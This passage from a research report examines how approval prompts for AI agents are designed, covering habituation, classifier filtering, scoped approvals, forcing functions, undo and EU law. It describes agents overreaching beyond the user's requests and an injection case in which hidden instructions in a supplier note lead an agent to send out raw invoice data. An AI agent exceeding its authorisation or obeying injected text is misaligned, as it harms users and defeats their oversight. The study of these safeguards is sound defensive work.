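The obvious remedy is to ask less often. If a model clears the actions it classifies as safe and opens a dialog only for the rest, each remaining prompt is more likely to concern a dangerous action. In the earlier example with 100,000 actions, the developer would see prompts for only the 483 that the classifier flagged. Of these, 83 are dangerous, or about one in six, compared with one in 1,000 among all actions.

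Some evidence suggests that fewer prompts help. Vance and colleagues cite an online experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues in which showing a dialog more often cut the share of people who immediately noticed a change in it to about a third.

The downside is that the 17 dangerous actions the classifier misses now run without anyone seeing them. This loss is small by Anthropic's figures. Its testers caught only about 5 percent of the commands the classifier missed, and at that rate a human reviewer would have stopped about one of the 17.

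The response to the 83 dangerous actions that were flagged matters much more. If developers who see all 100,000 prompts are so habituated that they refuse only 5 percent of dangerous commands, they stop five. If they see only the flagged actions and refuse 17 percent of the dangerous ones, as Anthropic's testers did early in a session, they stop about 14. Automatically blocking every flagged action would stop all 83, but it would also block the 400 harmless actions that the developer could have approved.

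Asking about flagged actions is therefore worthwhile only if people treat those prompts differently from the ones they used to click through. Pre-selecting "Deny" and showing why the action was flagged might encourage that, but an experiment by Yan suggests that filtering alone may not.

### User-written rules and the answer "ask"

Yan recruited 113 people who didn't work in software to supervise a simulated assistant through a scripted day of email, travel and purchases. The assistant proposed 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, and the other seven were overreach, such as reading private messages, buying a $25 airport lounge pass and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

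One group approved or denied every action. For the second group, a language model had decided in advance which actions needed a prompt. It let eight run and asked the user about ten, including all seven cases of overreach. The third group set their own rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories (spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information).

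| | Approve every action | Automated review | User-written rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average time spent | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Automated review raised the share of prompts that concerned overreach from 7 in 18 to 7 in 10, but people did not block more of the overreach. This was a mild test, because 18 prompts in a couple of minutes leave little time for habituation. The prompts also described each action neutrally, without a risk label or a recommended answer.

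The group with user-written rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, its blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of the group asked to approve each action and 14.5 points lower than that of the group with automated review, although the second difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which deferred the decision to a prompt. They approved 133 of the 199 prompts that concerned overreach. Another 15 actions ran automatically under "allow" rules.

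The "ask" rules sent decisions back to users, but they don't explain why users then approved so many. People who answered every prompt approved 40 percent of the overreach, compared with 67 percent in the group with rules. If the group with rules had approved at the other group's rate, it would have blocked about 61 percent of the overreach, slightly more than the other group did. Writing a rule may make people feel already protected, and participants did report a strong sense of control. But Yan's experiment can't identify the cause because the groups differed in several ways.

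Before the task, some participants said the assistant should never take certain actions. When they later got a prompt for one of these actions under an "ask" rule, they approved it in 24 of 56 cases.

Overreach isn't always harmful. Almost everyone approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, and many people might be happy with a $12 travel insurance policy they hadn't asked for. The money and messages were also imaginary. Late in recruitment, Yan assigned all new participants to the group with rules, but the result was similar among the 94 people recruited before that.

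Choosing "ask" only postpones the decision, though it may feel like the cautious middle option. All the private-data actions in the simulated day were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without disrupting the tasks. Of the 35 participants, 23 chose "ask" for that category, perhaps reasonably, since they couldn't know what the assistant would request.

### Reusing an approval within limits

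Many prompts repeat a question the user has already answered. An "Always Allow" button removes the repetition but usually covers far more than the user had in mind. For example, a user who clicks it for a file-search tool so the agent can find a price list has also allowed the tool to search their home folder.

Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, describe ConLeash, a program that sits between an agent and its outside tools and reuses an approval only within set limits. It describes each call by four properties: the location it reads from or acts on, where the output goes, how sensitive the data is, and what the call does, such as reading or writing. If $\varphi$ is the new call and $\varphi'$ is an earlier approval, the call runs without a prompt when

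$$\varphi \sqsubseteq \varphi'$$

which means that the call is no broader than the approval on any of the four properties. Otherwise the user sees a new prompt.

That prompt lets the user choose how much access to grant. When an agent wants to search for pricing data, the user might allow it to search one file or the whole sales folder. The agent can then search within the chosen area without another prompt, but searching the home folder requires a new one. Users can also write fixed rules in ordinary language that override every approval, such as never sending files from outside the project to external recipients. ConLeash tracks sensitive data as it passes between tools, so an agent can't get around the rule by compressing a file before emailing it.

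A language model assigns the four properties, and a conventional program uses them to decide. The same properties therefore always lead to the same decision, but that decision can be wrong if the model assigns a property incorrectly. ConLeash made the right decision at 98.2 percent of steps on 984 sequences of tool calls, which a language model had largely generated for the test.

Li and colleagues also replayed 50 real sessions from six developers and found that the agent exceeded what the user had approved in 291 of 1,435 calls. ConLeash detected 278 of these, Claude Code's auto mode detected six, and tool-level "Always Allow" detected none. The comparison favours ConLeash because its own properties define what counts as exceeding an approval. Auto mode judges whether an action is dangerous in itself, not whether it exceeds an earlier approval, and many of the 291 calls may have been harmless.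 The two could be used together. In Anthropic's tests, auto mode's classifier sometimes treated an earlier approval as permission for a similar action, a mistake that an explicit limit on each approval addresses.

If each detected case had opened a dialog, the developers would still have had to answer a prompt for about one call in five.

In a study of 16 people, participants chose a limited "Always Allow" in 46.3 percent of their decisions with ConLeash, and a tool-wide "Always Allow" in 13.3 percent of their decisions with ordinary prompts. Earlier approvals covered 41.9 percent of calls, so those calls ran without a prompt. Fifteen of the 16 preferred ConLeash. These results show which permissions people grant when they have narrower choices, but not whether they refuse the right calls. Before the study, 13 participants had said they used "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts, and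 someone with that habit could pick the widest option for the same reason.

Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences, because they may reflect fatigue. The warning applies to any system that learns from past answers. If a developer approved 20 pushes without reading the prompts, a rule based on those approvals would keep treating that inattention as a preference.

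Reusing approvals also makes the choice of pre-selected answer more important. With "Allow Once" as the default, a careless press of Return lets one command through. If a dialog pre-selected "allow anywhere in this folder", the same keypress would approve every later call in that folder, and the developer would see no further prompts that might help them notice the mistake.

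## Dialog designs that keep the decision with the user

The design of each prompt matters more once a product shows fewer of them. Users accept prompts uncritically for different reasons, and different designs address different reasons. For example, a delay before the "Approve" button becomes active may help a developer who presses Return out of habit, but not one who reads the command and then relies on the risk score to decide.

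### Answering before the score appears

A dialog could ask the developer for an answer before showing the risk score, so that the score can't anchor their first judgement, and then let them change it. This arrangement gave the most accurate predictions in Green and Chen's experiment, although most of the improvement was already present in people's first answers. The score can still influence the final answer. In Rosbach and colleagues' study, pathologists who answered first still moved about halfway to the AI's value, on average.

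Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this arrangement as one of three cognitive forcing functions, designs that make people stop and think at the moment of decision. Medicine already used such designs, including checklists and diagnostic time-outs. In the experiment, 199 people looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and chose a similar-tasting replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 percent of the time. Each person worked under one or two of six conditions:

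- No AI: the picture alone.
- Explanation: the AI's suggestions, with figures for carbohydrates and flavour.
- Uncertainty: the same, plus the AI's confidence when it was unsure.
- On demand: the suggestions appeared only if the person clicked a button.
- Update: the person answered first, then saw the suggestions and could change the answer.
- Wait: the suggestions appeared after 30 seconds.

The last three are the forcing designs, which did not differ significantly from one another. The two designs that showed advice immediately also did not differ significantly from each other.

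| Picking the high-carbohydrate ingredient | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced reliance on wrong advice, but when the AI was wrong, people still answered correctly far less often than they would have without it. Overall accuracy did not improve. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so the table implies that accuracy on the questions it got right was about 72 percent with immediate advice and 67 percent with forcing. If those rough figures held elsewhere, forcing would produce more correct answers only where the advice was wrong more than about one time in five. In the earlier example with 100,000 actions, the "Deny" defaults passed that threshold, since about five in six were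 wrong, but the "Approve" defaults did not. A designer might still use forcing on "Approve" defaults, accepting some extra refusals of harmless commands to catch a dangerous one.

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, versus 2.64), but did not trust or like them significantly less. Buçinca and colleagues still describe a trade-off, because people who liked and trusted the system less did better when the AI was wrong. That correlation could simply mean that sceptical people check more.

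They also report that forcing mainly helped people who enjoy demanding thought. When the AI was wrong, the share of these people who got both the ingredient and its replacement right rose from 2 to 11 percent, while the share among the others rose from 3 to 6 percent, which was not a significant change. But both groups improved by similar amounts at picking the ingredient (from 8 to 29 percent and from 9 to 26 percent), which weakens the evidence that they benefited unequally.

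Later evidence is mixed. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) lists forcing among the interventions that help, but another review, *Who Does What?*, notes studies in which forcing may have worsened automation bias.

The content of the question seems to matter. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plan for a writing task. Asking them to identify the plan's assumptions reduced over-reliance the most and did not increase mental effort. Also asking what would happen if a step changed brought no further benefit. Participants still rated the what-if question more helpful, so a designer who relied on user ratings would have picked the less effective design. In an approval prompt, the better question might be whether anyone else is using the branch.

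Answering first also has a drawback, because people defend their first answers. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed over 41,000 judgements from ten datasets. When people's own answers conflicted with the AI's, they rejected 80 percent of its wrong advice but accepted only 34 percent of its correct advice. Berger and colleagues calculated that keeping the person's answer separate from the AI's, and asking a second person when the two disagreed, would raise accuracy by about 4.5 percentage points compared with showing people the AI's advice. The second person would be needed in 22 to 49 percent of cases. If a colleague took that role for an agent's confirmation prompts, they could judge how dangerous an action was but might not know what the developer had authorised.

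A dialog that asks for the developer's answer before showing a risk score could also accept "Not sure". *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that seeing advice makes people less willing to admit ignorance, and that paying them for accuracy doesn't fully restore that willingness. If the developer chooses "Not sure", the dialog could then show more detail.

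### Active choice

An active-choice dialog has no pre-selected button, so no option is made easier to choose and no highlight implies a recommendation. The user has to make one extra movement per prompt. The design doesn't make anyone read the command, and someone who has learned to click "Approve" can keep doing so.

MedPath's *A Pragmatic Trial of an Active Choice Nudge* describes a hospital trial, NCT05502861, that combines active choice with a risk model. The trial covers six University of Pennsylvania hospitals and about 16,000 patients whose predicted risk of dying within six months is roughly 40 percent or more. Clinicians use a prompt in the medical record to choose whether to provide palliative care themselves, consult a specialist or defer the decision, according to the trial-listing site Syfrah. The main outcome is days alive and out of hospital over six months. PlainTrial lists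 the trial as active but no longer recruiting, and no results appear to be out yet.

In this trial, the score determines which patients trigger a prompt but doesn't pre-select an answer. The trial compares prompting with usual care, so the results should show whether prompting helps, but not whether active choice works better than a pre-selected consultation.

Some of the same researchers have completed a related trial in 17 intensive care units in North Carolina. Courtright, Singh and colleagues tested one prompt asking clinicians to predict how the patient would be doing in six months, and another asking whether they had offered care focused on comfort (*Nudging Clinicians to Promote Serious Illness Communication for Critically Ill Patients*). Courtright says clinicians responded to 75 percent of the prompts, although responding was optional. She says hospital staff had warned her that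 the response rate for alerts is usually about 10 percent (Smith's podcast interview, *Nudges for Prognosis and Comfort Care in the ICU*).

Neither prompt shortened hospital stays. The request for a prediction seems to have changed nothing. Comfort-care orders came earlier with the question about comfort care (after 3.6 days instead of 4.5), and PAIR, the research centre that ran the trial, reports higher hospice enrolment (10.9 percent compared with 7.3). The trial had more than 20 secondary outcomes, so these differences could be due to chance. The comfort-care prompt required a reason only if the answer was no, so it favoured yes even without a default.

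### A default only when the score is clear

If a dialog pre-selects an answer only when the risk score is very low or very high, a recommendation barely better than a guess won't displace the user's sound judgement. McLaughlin and Spiess's theory supports this design, but their hiring game gave mixed results.

Syfrah lists a trial in which a predicted mortality risk of 95 percent triggers a default palliative care order. Clinicians have 24 hours to cancel the order. Patients with a one-year risk of 70 to 94 percent receive usual care.

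A developer may take a missing default as a sign of safety, so the dialog should state that the check was inconclusive, and why.

### Extra effort to approve

A delay or typed confirmation interrupts the habit of approving without reading. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013), in *Your Attention Please*, tested several ways of drawing attention to the most important field in a dialog. In their first experiment, 2,277 people who thought they were reviewing online games saw what looked like a Windows prompt to install software. The prompt listed the publisher as Microsoft for some people and "Miicr0s0ft" for others. In another experiment, people repeatedly answered the same harmless dialog until the key field told them to press "No".

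| | Installed from the fake publisher | Installed from the real publisher | Noticed the changed field at once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain dialog | 61% | 63% | 14% |
| Yellow text on black | 39% | 65% | 15% |
| Moving highlight and a five-second delay | 31% | 60% | 59% |
| Moving the mouse across the field | 36% | 56% | 58% |
| Retyping the field | 32% | 60% | 74% |

With the plain dialog, people installed software from the fake publisher almost as often as from the real one. The delay and the retyping roughly halved the harmful installations and barely changed the harmless ones, so people were telling the two apart better, not just refusing more often. Colour helped people who were seeing the dialog for the first time but had almost no effect after they had seen it repeatedly, which is a reason not to rely on a red risk label alone.

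Reading the publisher's name did not always stop people from installing the software. About a quarter of those who had to retype the name installed the software from the fake publisher and could later identify the name. In a pilot, people who did this often said their antivirus software made it safe.

A longer delay can also discourage people from approving harmless requests. In a second experiment with 573 people, some saw a game request access to every file on the computer, and others saw it request a harmless website cookie. Increasing the delay from five seconds to ten lowered approval of the dangerous request from 27 to 19 percent and of the harmless one from 36 to 24 percent. These groups had only about 35 people each, so the percentages are rough.

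The repetition experiment didn't involve a security decision, and the changed field offered people a chance to finish early, which those annoyed by the slower dialogs may have been more alert to. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues' results are therefore good evidence that effort can direct attention, but weaker evidence of how much it would improve approvals of an agent's actions.

Cloudscape recommends a confirmation input when an irreversible action affects a single resource, and a warning that lists the resources when it affects several. The text the user has to type probably matters, because users can type "confirm" without reading the prompt but have to look at the name of the branch at risk to retype it. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues also disabled pasting for this reason.

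### Equal effort for both answers

People may keep a wrong default because changing it takes too much work. Making both answers equally easy to choose removes that reason. Nobody seems to have tested this directly in approval prompts, but in related experiments, people rejected cookies less often when "Reject" was hidden behind a menu, and they accepted more wrong values when correcting them meant typing in the right one.

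Scott Halpern, one of the researchers Smith interviewed, distinguishes ordinary defaults from "sludge", such as burying the alternative behind 27 clicks. Any default makes one answer slightly harder to choose, and often some default is unavoidable. By that standard, a focused "Deny" beside a visible "Approve" is an ordinary default, while a form that demands a written reason for every approval is much closer to sludge.

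Making refusal as easy as approval also means offering a similar range of options for each. Claude Code's shell prompt can offer three forms of "yes" and one "no", so a developer can stop repeated questions by approving more broadly but not by refusing more broadly. A "Deny for this session" option would let them stop the questions by refusing, too.

This principle conflicts with the typed confirmations described above. Requiring extra effort to approve an action is easiest to justify when approving it could do far more damage than denying it. When designers can't tell which answer is better, they have no good reason to make either one harder to choose.

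### Stating consequences and reversibility

A description of a command's consequences lets the developer compare them with what they asked for, while a label such as "high risk" gives them only a conclusion to accept or reject. The description also helps when a command's text doesn't show what it does, as with `make clean` or, in an example from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, `python3 setup.py`.

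*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies actions that look harmless on their own. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice data into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The user had approved the recipient, and the filename doesn't look suspicious.

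In the experiment, 80 volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful actions. Each volunteer used one of four prompts. The fourth prompt directly stated the action's consequence, for example that the attachment contained raw invoice rows, and linked that statement to the recorded events behind it. It did not indicate whether the action broke the user's rules.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
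| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of events | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

More information clearly went with fewer harmful approvals, though people took twice as long and rejected a few more harmless actions. The benefit of the consequence statement is uncertain. After adjustment, the statement lowered harmful approvals by 7.9 points compared with the log, but the 95 percent interval ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful actions with either version.

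A clear summary can also make people too confident. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and feel more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

The summary also has to be accurate. In a separate test, the monitor behind Hossain and colleagues' prompt detected 89.2 percent of 120 harmful actions. The prompt would not show any consequence the monitor missed. The monitor uses recorded events and ignores the agent's own account, which an attacker might have influenced.

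Cloudscape also tells designers to state whether the user can reverse the change. In its sample prompt for a software release, traffic will move to the new version over about 10 minutes, and the user can roll back for 24 hours. This detail is more useful than "medium risk" because the user knows how long they have to notice a mistake.

### Undo after the fact

Letting the user undo an action can keep a careless approval from causing lasting harm. It is the only one of these designs that still works when nobody reads the prompt, provided somebody notices the problem later.

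An undo command isn't enough. According to *Can You Undo It?* (2026), reliable restoration requires:

- a record of the earlier state
- permission to restore it
- a recovery method that someone has verified
- protection for work done since the action
- no irreversible effects outside the system

The paper distinguishes exact restoration from compensation, which makes up for an effect without removing it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) similarly advises describing undo by its consequences, since reverting a local file doesn't retract a published release. It argues that actions that are harder to repair should require more evidence and independent review beforehand.

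Few systems protect users with rollback. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with persistent memory, found some form of it in only 27 of 435 works. Even fewer included a way to undo effects outside the system, such as a payment.

With undo, people also check later, when the agent may already have built on the mistake. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) reports that letting people confirm an agent's work at intermediate steps, instead of only at the end, cut task time by 13.5 percent, and that 81 percent of the 48 participants preferred it. A checkpoint can therefore save time if it catches an error early.

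### Redesigning a prompt to delete branches

Suppose a developer asks an agent to clean up old branches (separate lines of work in a code repository), and the agent proposes deleting three from the shared server. If a branch contains commits (saved changes) that are on no other branch, deleting it could lose that work.

The prompt could take three forms, depending on the score:

| | Low score | Uncertain score | High score |
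| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wording | "Delete 3 remote branches? All their commits are also in main. You can restore the branches from this session's log." | "Delete 3 remote branches? The check could not tell whether login-fix contains work saved nowhere else." | "Delete 3 remote branches? login-fix contains 12 commits by Priya that are on no other branch. You may not be able to recover them." |
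| Focused button | "Delete branches" | None; focus is on the heading | "Keep branches" |
| Effort to delete | Press Return | Click the button or press D | Type "login-fix", then click "Delete branches" |
| Effort to keep | Press Escape | Click the button or press K | Press Return |

All three versions link to the list of commits. The uncertain and high-score versions also offer "Delete the other 2", so the developer can finish most of the job without risking Priya's work. None of them shows a percentage, because the facts behind the score are more useful for this decision.

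The support for these choices varies:

| Choice | Basis |
| --- | --- |
| Naming the work at risk | Evidence: people approved fewer harmful actions when they saw more of the facts, though the best wording is uncertain |
| Retyping the branch name | Evidence: retyping a key field improved attention and reduced harmful installations, but not in agent prompts |
| Focusing "Keep branches" at high scores | Indirect evidence: Chrome's redesigned warnings changed behaviour, but combined emphasis with extra effort |
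| Focusing nothing at uncertain scores | Mostly judgement, with some support from theory |
| Focusing "Delete branches" at low scores | Judgement: a mistake should be recoverable, and most such requests are harmless |
| Offering "Delete the other 2" | Judgement |
| Where "low" ends and "high" begins | Judgement about the cost of each mistake, applied to a calibrated score |

The low-score version is the most debatable because it makes a mistaken deletion easier when the check is wrong and the developer presses Return without reading. The software should therefore save a copy of the branches first, and show this version only after confirming that the copy works. A team that doesn't trust its risk model could use the uncertain version instead, but developers would then have to make an extra decision for each harmless deletion.

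### When friction wears out

People may eventually get used to these designs too. In Bravo-Lillo and colleagues' repetition experiment, the median time to complete the mouse movement fell from 37 seconds on the first attempt to under five seconds. The shorter time makes the task less annoying, but it also shows that an unfamiliar obstacle quickly becomes routine. People can also turn the prompts off, as many Claude Code users have.

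The same experiment shows that people who get faster aren't necessarily reading less. After about 22 repetitions, people using the slower designs were still far more likely to notice the changed field than people using a plain dialog. But those repetitions took only two and a half minutes, and Vance and colleagues saw people's responses to security warnings decline over three weeks. No comparable test has followed typed confirmations in agent prompts.

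A stronger reply to the objection is to save the extra effort for rare cases. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using their most effective designs only when a model predicts that they will substantially improve the decision. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) offers some support for this. People made better decisions when they had to consider advice closely at times of high trust in the AI, but not when they saw a ten-second "AI is thinking" message at times of low trust. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Microsoft's similar argument that only high-impact or uncertain actions should go to a human reviewer.

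In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the most informative prompt took about 17 seconds longer than the plain one. If a developer's agent proposes 200 actions a day, showing the informative prompt for every action would add nearly an hour. Showing it only for actions a classifier flags would add about 17 seconds, since the classifier would flag about one action a day at the rates in the earlier example with 100,000 actions.

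Even if typed confirmations are rare, most of the flagged actions would still be harmless, so the developer might learn to treat the typing as a formality. Linking effort to the score also gives attackers another reason to make a dangerous action look safe, since a low score would bring up the easiest prompt to approve. The Singapore Consensus notes that Google DeepMind's researchers already anticipate attacks that tire reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries. A product could therefore require typed confirmation for a few kinds of irreversible action, whatever their score.

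## Consent, manipulation and the law on pre-selected choices

A highlighted "Deny" and a typed confirmation both push a developer towards an answer that someone else picked in advance. This may protect the developer's work, or it may mainly benefit the company that built the prompt.

### The case for defaults, and the objections

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein gave the best-known defence of defaults in their book *Nudge* (2008). They argue that designers often can't avoid influencing people, because any layout of a form or a cafeteria counter favours some choices over others. In their view, designers may as well favour the choices people would judge best for themselves, provided that anyone who disagrees can easily choose otherwise.

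The claim that influence is unavoidable is weaker for approval prompts than for a choice like pension enrolment. If an employee says nothing, the employer has to either enrol them or leave them out, but an approval prompt can wait with no button selected. Designers still have to order the buttons and decide what happens if nobody answers, so they can reduce their influence but not remove it.

Smith, Goldstein and Johnson (2013), in *Choice without Awareness*, call defaults "hidden persuaders" in some settings. They propose "smart defaults", which a company fits to what it knows about each customer, rather than always requiring an active choice, because people often have no settled preference and other influences they don't notice can take the default's place. A risk-driven default is similar, but the designer fits it to the action instead of the person. Smith, Goldstein and Johnson also hold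 a company responsible for the mistakes its customers make when it misuses a default.

Rea (2015), in *Not Mere Trickery*, reports that a team led by Carnegie Mellon University found that defaults still influenced people who had been told about them. This counts against critics' objection that defaults work only because people don't notice them. Steffel, Williams and Pogacar (2016), in *Ethically Deployed Defaults*, suggest that the influence persists because even people who know about the default think mainly about reasons to choose it. Asking them to state a preference for the default or its alternative reduced the effect.

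These findings support the defenders' case, since a default that still works after it is disclosed doesn't depend on secrecy. They also suggest that a designer can't rely on disclosure to restore a free choice. A line such as "Deny is selected because a model rated this command high risk" may tell the developer what to check, but it probably won't cancel the default's influence.

The objection is harder to answer when the designer gains from one of the choices. An agent that interrupts less often seems more capable, and a vendor that charges by usage earns more when the agent keeps working. But the vendor loses customers after a widely reported accident, so not all of its interests favour approval. A reasonable test is whether users who understood the prompt would want the default, and whether the vendor would keep that default if it gained nothing from the user's choice. Microsoft's "Allow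 Once" does better on this test than Cursor's pre-ticked "Enable Auto-review" box, because "Allow Once" covers only the command on the screen.

Confirming a pre-selected option also moves responsibility to the user. If a developer presses Return on a highlighted "Approve" and the force-push destroys a colleague's work, the log records that a person authorised it. An investigator can't tell how much the vendor's choices contributed unless the log also records the score, the threshold and which button was pre-selected.

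### Who decides what each error costs

The threshold, which looks like a technical setting, determines how many blocked harmless actions are as bad as one allowed harmful action. By the threshold formula, switching to "Deny" at a 10 percent risk of harm treats allowing a harmful action as 9 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, and switching at 1 percent treats it as 99 times as bad.

Suppose a vendor sets the risk threshold at 10 percent, and a team that runs a hospital database would have set it at 1 percent. If 1,000 actions score between those two values and their average risk is 4 percent, 40 of them are harmful. The prompt highlights "Approve" for all 1,000.

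| Total cost, in blocked harmless actions | Vendor's weights | Hospital team's weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approve all 1,000 | 360 | 3,960 |
| Deny all 1,000 | 960 | 960 |

The vendor and the team can agree on every score and still want opposite defaults. If the team keeps the vendor's default, its losses are, by its own estimate, about four times what they would have been if it had denied everything.

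A vendor can also be more cautious than its users want. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that a provider with a legal duty to guard against over-reliance has a reason to encourage people to correct the system too much. The organisation using the system then bears the consequences when its staff reject sound outputs. In the force-push example, the colleagues whose work is at risk have no say in setting the threshold.

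Vendors could publish the cost ratio behind a threshold and let each organisation change it. Many organisations would presumably keep the vendor's ratio, since it would be a default too.

### Planet49: a pre-ticked box is not consent

European law deals with pre-selected choices most directly in its rules on consent. In *Verbraucherzentrale Bundesverband eV v Planet49 GmbH* (2019), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered an online lottery that the gaming company Planet49 ran in Germany in 2013. The entry form had two checkboxes below the fields for name and address. To enter, people had to tick the first, which allowed sponsors to contact them. The second was already ticked and allowed Planet49 to place cookies that tracked visits to advertisers' websites.

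A German consumer federation sued. An appeal court in Frankfurt accepted the second box, which was pre-ticked, partly because users would realise they could untick it, but the CJEU held that a pre-ticked box is not valid consent.

The rule at issue requires consent before anyone stores information on a user's device or reads information already there, with limited exceptions. The court took consent to mean active behaviour, and leaving a box ticked isn't active. It also noted that a website can't tell whether a person who left the box ticked agreed, skipped the text or never saw the box. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, is stricter, and its preamble expressly rules out silence, pre-ticked boxes and inactivity as consent.

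Planet49 argued that people had agreed by pressing the button to enter the lottery. The court rejected this because consent has to concern the specific use of data, and a website can't infer it from something the person did for another purpose.

The problem of proof applies equally to approval logs, which don't show whether a developer read the command before pressing Return.

### SCHUFA: when a score is itself a decision

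SCHUFA, a German credit agency, estimates how likely people are to repay a loan and sells the scores to lenders. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. The agency told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that the lenders made the decisions.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. The CJEU listed three conditions, all of which must hold:

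- there is a decision
- it is based solely on automated processing
- it has legal effects on the person, or affects them in a similarly significant way

The court held that producing a score meets these conditions when a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter a contract with the person. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the court reasoned, the applicant could be left without an explanation. The agency would not have to give one, since it had not made the decision, and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated.

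This kind of scoring is therefore prohibited unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person must have safeguards, including a right to human intervention.

The legal commentary site Verfassungsblog (2023) observes that the result depends on a finding of fact about how the banks behaved. The override rate therefore matters legally, although the court set no percentage. Kentucky's judges, who often overruled the recommendation to release, differ greatly from banks that almost always refuse. If people rarely change a pre-selected answer, the score behind it could come closer to being a decision, even though a person still presses the button.

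### Article 14 of the AI Act

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to remain aware of their tendency to over-rely on the system, which the Act calls automation bias, and to disregard, override or reverse its output in any particular situation.

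The article does not ban pre-selected answers. A default that the user can reverse with one visible click seems compatible with it. A rule that requires written reasons only for overrides is harder to reconcile with the power to override.

As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, no earlier EU law mentions a specific cognitive bias. They see a considerable risk that providers will only add a notice about automation bias. Skitka's experiment with reminders suggests that a notice would have little effect. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that providers should have to take measures that make over-reliance less likely, because the article requires effective oversight. Some causes of over-reliance, such as workload, are outside the provider's control, and the separate duties of organisations that use the systems don't mention automation bias.

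Enforcement will also be difficult. A single decision rarely proves automation bias, and for many decisions nobody knows the right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts, who could check the timestamps of decisions for signs of inattention. They also conclude that complying with Article 14 of the AI Act doesn't rule out an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. For example, a bank clerk may know about automation bias and still refuse every applicant with a low score.

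Article 14 doesn't bind anyone yet. In July 2026 the EU adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the duties for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The law firm Cobalt notes that the date for the Act's transparency duties did not change.

| Part of the AI Act | Applies from |
| --- | --- |
| Bans on certain practices, including some manipulative techniques (Article 5) | 2 February 2025 |
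| Measures to support staff's understanding of AI (Article 4, in a weaker form since July 2026) | 2 February 2025 |
| Transparency, such as telling people they are dealing with an AI (Article 50) | 2 August 2026 |
| Human oversight in listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 |
| Human oversight of high-risk AI in regulated products, such as some medical devices | 2 August 2028, postponed from 2 August 2027 |

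High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes. A recruitment tool released to private employers in 2027 could therefore remain exempt from Article 14 for years.

### Deceptive design on online platforms

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from designing their interfaces in ways that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. Bad intentions aren't necessary, since Recital 67, part of the Act's preamble, describes "dark patterns" as practices that do this "either on purpose or in effect". The preamble's examples include giving some choices more visual prominence than others, as a highlighted button does.

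The ban applies only to online platforms, which the Act defines as services that store their users' content and make it available to the public, such as marketplaces and social networks. It also excludes practices that the GDPR or the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices already covers, and that directive covers much of what companies do to consumers.

The law firm Osborne Clarke writes in *Digital Fairness Act Unpacked* that EU law has no official definition of dark patterns beyond online platforms. In a consultation on a possible new law, the European Commission described them as unfair commercial practices in interface design that can lead consumers to decisions they would not otherwise have taken. Chrome's redesigned security warning led millions of people to such decisions, but few would call it a dark pattern. The Commission's description therefore relies on the word "unfair"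 to separate protective defaults from exploitative ones, without explaining how to do so.

### Which agent prompts the rules reach

The same two buttons can fall under different rules depending on what the agent is doing and whom the decision affects.

| Prompt | Rules that could apply |
| --- | --- |
| A coding agent asks a developer to approve a force-push | None that governs the choice of default |
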